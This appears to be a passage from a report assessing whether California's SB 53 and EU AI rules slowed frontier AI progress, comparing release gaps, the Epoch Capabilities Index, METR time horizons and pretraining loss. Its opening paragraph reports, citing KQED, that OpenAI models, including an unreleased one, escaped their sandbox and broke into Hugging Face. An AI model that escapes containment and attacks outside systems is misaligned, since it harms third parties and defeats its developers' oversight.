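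OpenAI also had a stronger model than the ones it was selling. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the models that broke into Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". GPT-5.6 had been generally available for a week when Hugging Face described the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, became generally available on 8 September. If the unnamed model was an early version of Astra, OpenAI had used it internally at least 54 days before releasing it.

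Outsiders learned about that model only because it escaped and OpenAI chose to disclose the incident. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require this disclosure.

A law that delays launches would lengthen the time between internal use and release. If that lag averaged four weeks before SB 53 and eight weeks after, the law would be a plausible cause, even if the number of releases per year stayed the same. Nobody can make this comparison yet, because labs seldom publish the date staff first used a model.

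### How often a new model takes the lead

One way to ignore minor updates is to count only models that beat every earlier model on a benchmark index. Keenable found 27 such models, using an index from the website temperature2. Its average of the five most recent gaps between them was 147.2 days at the end of 2024, 15.8 at the end of 2025 and 28.2 by July 2026.

The drop during 2025 spans the start of the GPAI obligations in August, but three figures are too few to show whether anything changed then. They also cover very different lengths of time, since five gaps of 147 days take two years and five gaps of 16 days take only 11 weeks, starting around mid-October 2025. Those weeks include the cluster of launches around Gemini 3, so the end of 2025 is an unusually fast period to use as a baseline.

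The result also depends on the index. The table repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's scores.

| Date | Five-gap average, Keenable | Five-gap average, Epoch AI's scores |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 147 days | 58 days |
| End of July 2025 | – | 71 days |
| End of 2025 | 16 days | 48 days |
| July 2026 | 28 days | 41 days |

After SB 53 took effect, new leaders arrived less often on Keenable's index but slightly more often on Epoch AI's. However, the Epoch AI average leaves out the gap that is still open. Epoch AI's data run to 13 August 2026, and no model had beaten Fable 5 in the 65 days since its release. Counting that gap as the fifth raises the average to at least 49 days, which eliminates the apparent speed-up.

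Very small improvements can also count as records. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but the uncertainty on a single score is usually plus or minus two or three points. A different set of benchmarks could easily have reversed their order and merged two gaps between records into one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so it can compare models even if they were never run on the same tests. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then fits a straight line through the scores of models that set a record on release. For models without reasoning (long step-by-step work before answering), the record rose by 6 points a year. Since OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year.

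That change of pace came almost a year before the GPAI obligations took effect. The table shows how much the best score rose in the periods relevant to the two laws.

| Period | Best score at start | Best score at end | Gain | New records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2024 to 1 August 2025 | 130.0 | 147.5 | 17.5 | 5 |
| 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | 147.5 | 162.5 | 15.0 | 8 |
| January to July 2025 | 142.7 | 147.5 | 4.8 | 3 |
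| January to July 2026 | 155.1 | 162.5 | 7.4 | 4 |

The five labs' flagship releases rose from 11 before the European date to 19 after it, counting Muse Spark 1.1, while the yearly gain in the best score fell slightly. The gain per flagship halved, from about 1.6 points to 0.8, which fits the switch to smaller, more frequent updates.

The fall from 17.5 to 15.0 points is not a sign that regulation slowed progress, because OpenAI's first reasoning models account for 12.7 points of the earlier gain, all before the end of 2024. Separate lines fitted to the reasoning-era records rise by 14.4 points a year before 2 August 2025 and 16.7 after. The difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could easily be chance.

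Individual models give the same impression. GPT-5, the first record after the GPAI obligations began to apply, was almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first after SB 53 took effect, scored 0.9 points below the line, or about 24 days behind. By April, GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it, or about 41 days ahead. But Epoch AI fitted the line to all these models, so a lasting slowdown would have pulled the line down too.

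The index is also too imprecise to detect a short delay. It rises 14 points a year, so a model released two weeks late would be only about 0.5 points behind the trend. Around the dates of both laws, a record-setting model would have had to be about ten weeks late to fall below Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval.

A point on the scale has no fixed meaning outside the benchmarks, so an increase from 6 to 14 points a year does not mean that models improve 2.3 times as fast. Whether progress appears to speed up can also depend on the measure. Epoch AI found that three of its four capability measures accelerated when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which used a coding test that gave models only five attempts and no external tools, did not.

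The industry's best score can also obscure differences between labs. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, pointed out that the acceleration that year was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's best score accelerated only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores support this. Anthropic gained about 11 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.5 that November, and about 23 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.

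Anthropic's acceleration began between the dates of the two laws, but a disclosure law is a less convincing explanation than either of two others. Nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI, and others attribute the acceleration to AI assistance with research.

### Task time horizons

In March 2025, METR introduced a more concrete measure, the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR measures length by how long a task takes a human expert, not how long the model works on it.

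Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the steps. Human experts do the tasks to establish how long each one takes, and each model attempts every task about eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half. If *b* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks.

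METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. It revised its tasks and estimates in January 2026, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly a tenfold rise each year. Anthropic put it at about four months, or an eightfold rise each year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks, and horizons were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

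The horizons of individual Claude models can support opposite conclusions about the laws. Anthropic gives horizons of about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, when both laws took effect. As with the ECI, the arrival of reasoning models boosted growth in the first year.

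METR revised its time-horizon test in the month California's SB 53 took effect, so an analyst who combines old and new estimates can mistake a change in measurement for a change in progress. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days later with a horizon of 12 hours. Across the California date alone, progress therefore appears to speed up to a doubling every eight weeks, but the two figures come from different versions of the test.

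Modelling choices also affect measured progress. METR (2026) found in a March analysis that capping task length at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. With a four-month doubling time, that equals two and a half to four weeks of progress, which is longer than many delays one might expect from paperwork.

METR's limited capacity is another problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model some time after its release, or not at all. The strongest models can also exceed what the tasks can measure, so METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. Still, METR did measure that model, even though the public could not use it and release counts left it out.

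Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, and progress is slower where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. A time horizon of many hours in software therefore doesn't mean that a model can do every part of a researcher's job for that long.

### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability the model gave to each correct token, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

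loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25%, its loss is about 1.0. A lower loss is better.

Labs normally keep their loss figures secret. OpenAI's chief scientist published some of OpenAI's in November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), to help developers agree on shared safety standards, although the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

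The METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of the OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second.

Recorded loss was almost flat around August 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) noted little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Capabilities rose a great deal over that period, but the gains came from later stages of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reported that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credited much of the gain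 to reinforcement learning.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure any of these gains. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated their size by comparing open-weight reasoning models (which anyone can download) that had the same loss but came from different dates. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The figure may differ for OpenAI or Anthropic, but it suggests that a lab could make substantial progress without improving loss.

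The measurement is imperfect because OpenAI used a small set of text from its own code, and its older models split text into tokens differently, which can affect the average. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend in the curve was an artefact, which Don't Worry About the Vase described as unlikely but possible. Loss figures from different labs are also hard to compare, although Anthropic's curve falls over time too. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published that curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

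### One measure slows while another speeds up

After SB 53 took effect, the average gap between benchmark leaders on Keenable's index grew from 16 days to 28, while OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall seven times as fast. Neither result proves whether the law slowed developers, though its critics could cite the first and its supporters the second.

The longer gaps are weak evidence of any change. If new leading models appear at random at a steady average rate, two sets of five gaps will differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. The later gaps also include the weeks when the federal government delayed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. At 28 days, the figure is still less than a fifth of what it was at the end of 2024, before either law applied.

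The trend in pretraining loss bends in February 2026, just after SB 53 took effect on 1 January, but this timing is misleading. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum thread, reports outside estimates that the largest pretraining runs take three to four months, so a model released in early February would have begun training before the law applied. There is also no obvious way that requiring developers to publish a safety report would make a model better at predicting code.

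Gw offered a more ordinary explanation, which was that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply the accumulated research and computing power almost at once. AI assistance with research may also have contributed. Both explanations are specific to OpenAI, whereas the benchmark-lead measure covers public models from many labs.

The bend in OpenAI's loss is an exception even among capability measures; the ECI shows no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR hypothesized in a research note of 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which would affect benchmark scores but not loss.

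The two results are also compatible, since a lab could advance faster internally while releasing its best models less often because of caution, a shortage of chips, federal requests or a transparency law.

### Matching the measure to the question

The right measure depends on what kind of slowdown someone is worried the laws have caused. Businesses waiting for better software need to know when models become publicly available. Comparing the newest models with the earlier trend requires measuring capability at release, and judging how fast AI is advancing requires evidence from inside the labs.

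| Question | Suitable measures | What a slowdown caused by a law would look like |
|---|---|---|
| How soon can the public use new models? | First access dates, days of availability, gaps between benchmark leaders | Later launches or longer waits for a better model |
| How capable are models when they come out? | ECI score or time horizon on the release date | New models score below the trend for their date |
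| How long do finished models stay inside the lab? | Days from internal access to release | The lag grows |
| How fast is the lab itself advancing? | Pretraining loss, together with capability scores for unreleased models | Progress slows before any launch |

Only the last kind of evidence can show whether a law slowed research itself, and outsiders rarely see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed example so far. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. A large slowdown in Anthropic's research since the laws took effect is therefore hard to believe, although progress might have been even faster without them. Anthropic redacted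 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the estimate.

For SB 53, the lag between internal access and release is probably the most useful missing figure, because developers must meet the law's main duty at launch. Large developers send the state summaries of internal risks. If these summaries gave the date staff first used each model, officials could calculate the lag, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to publish them.
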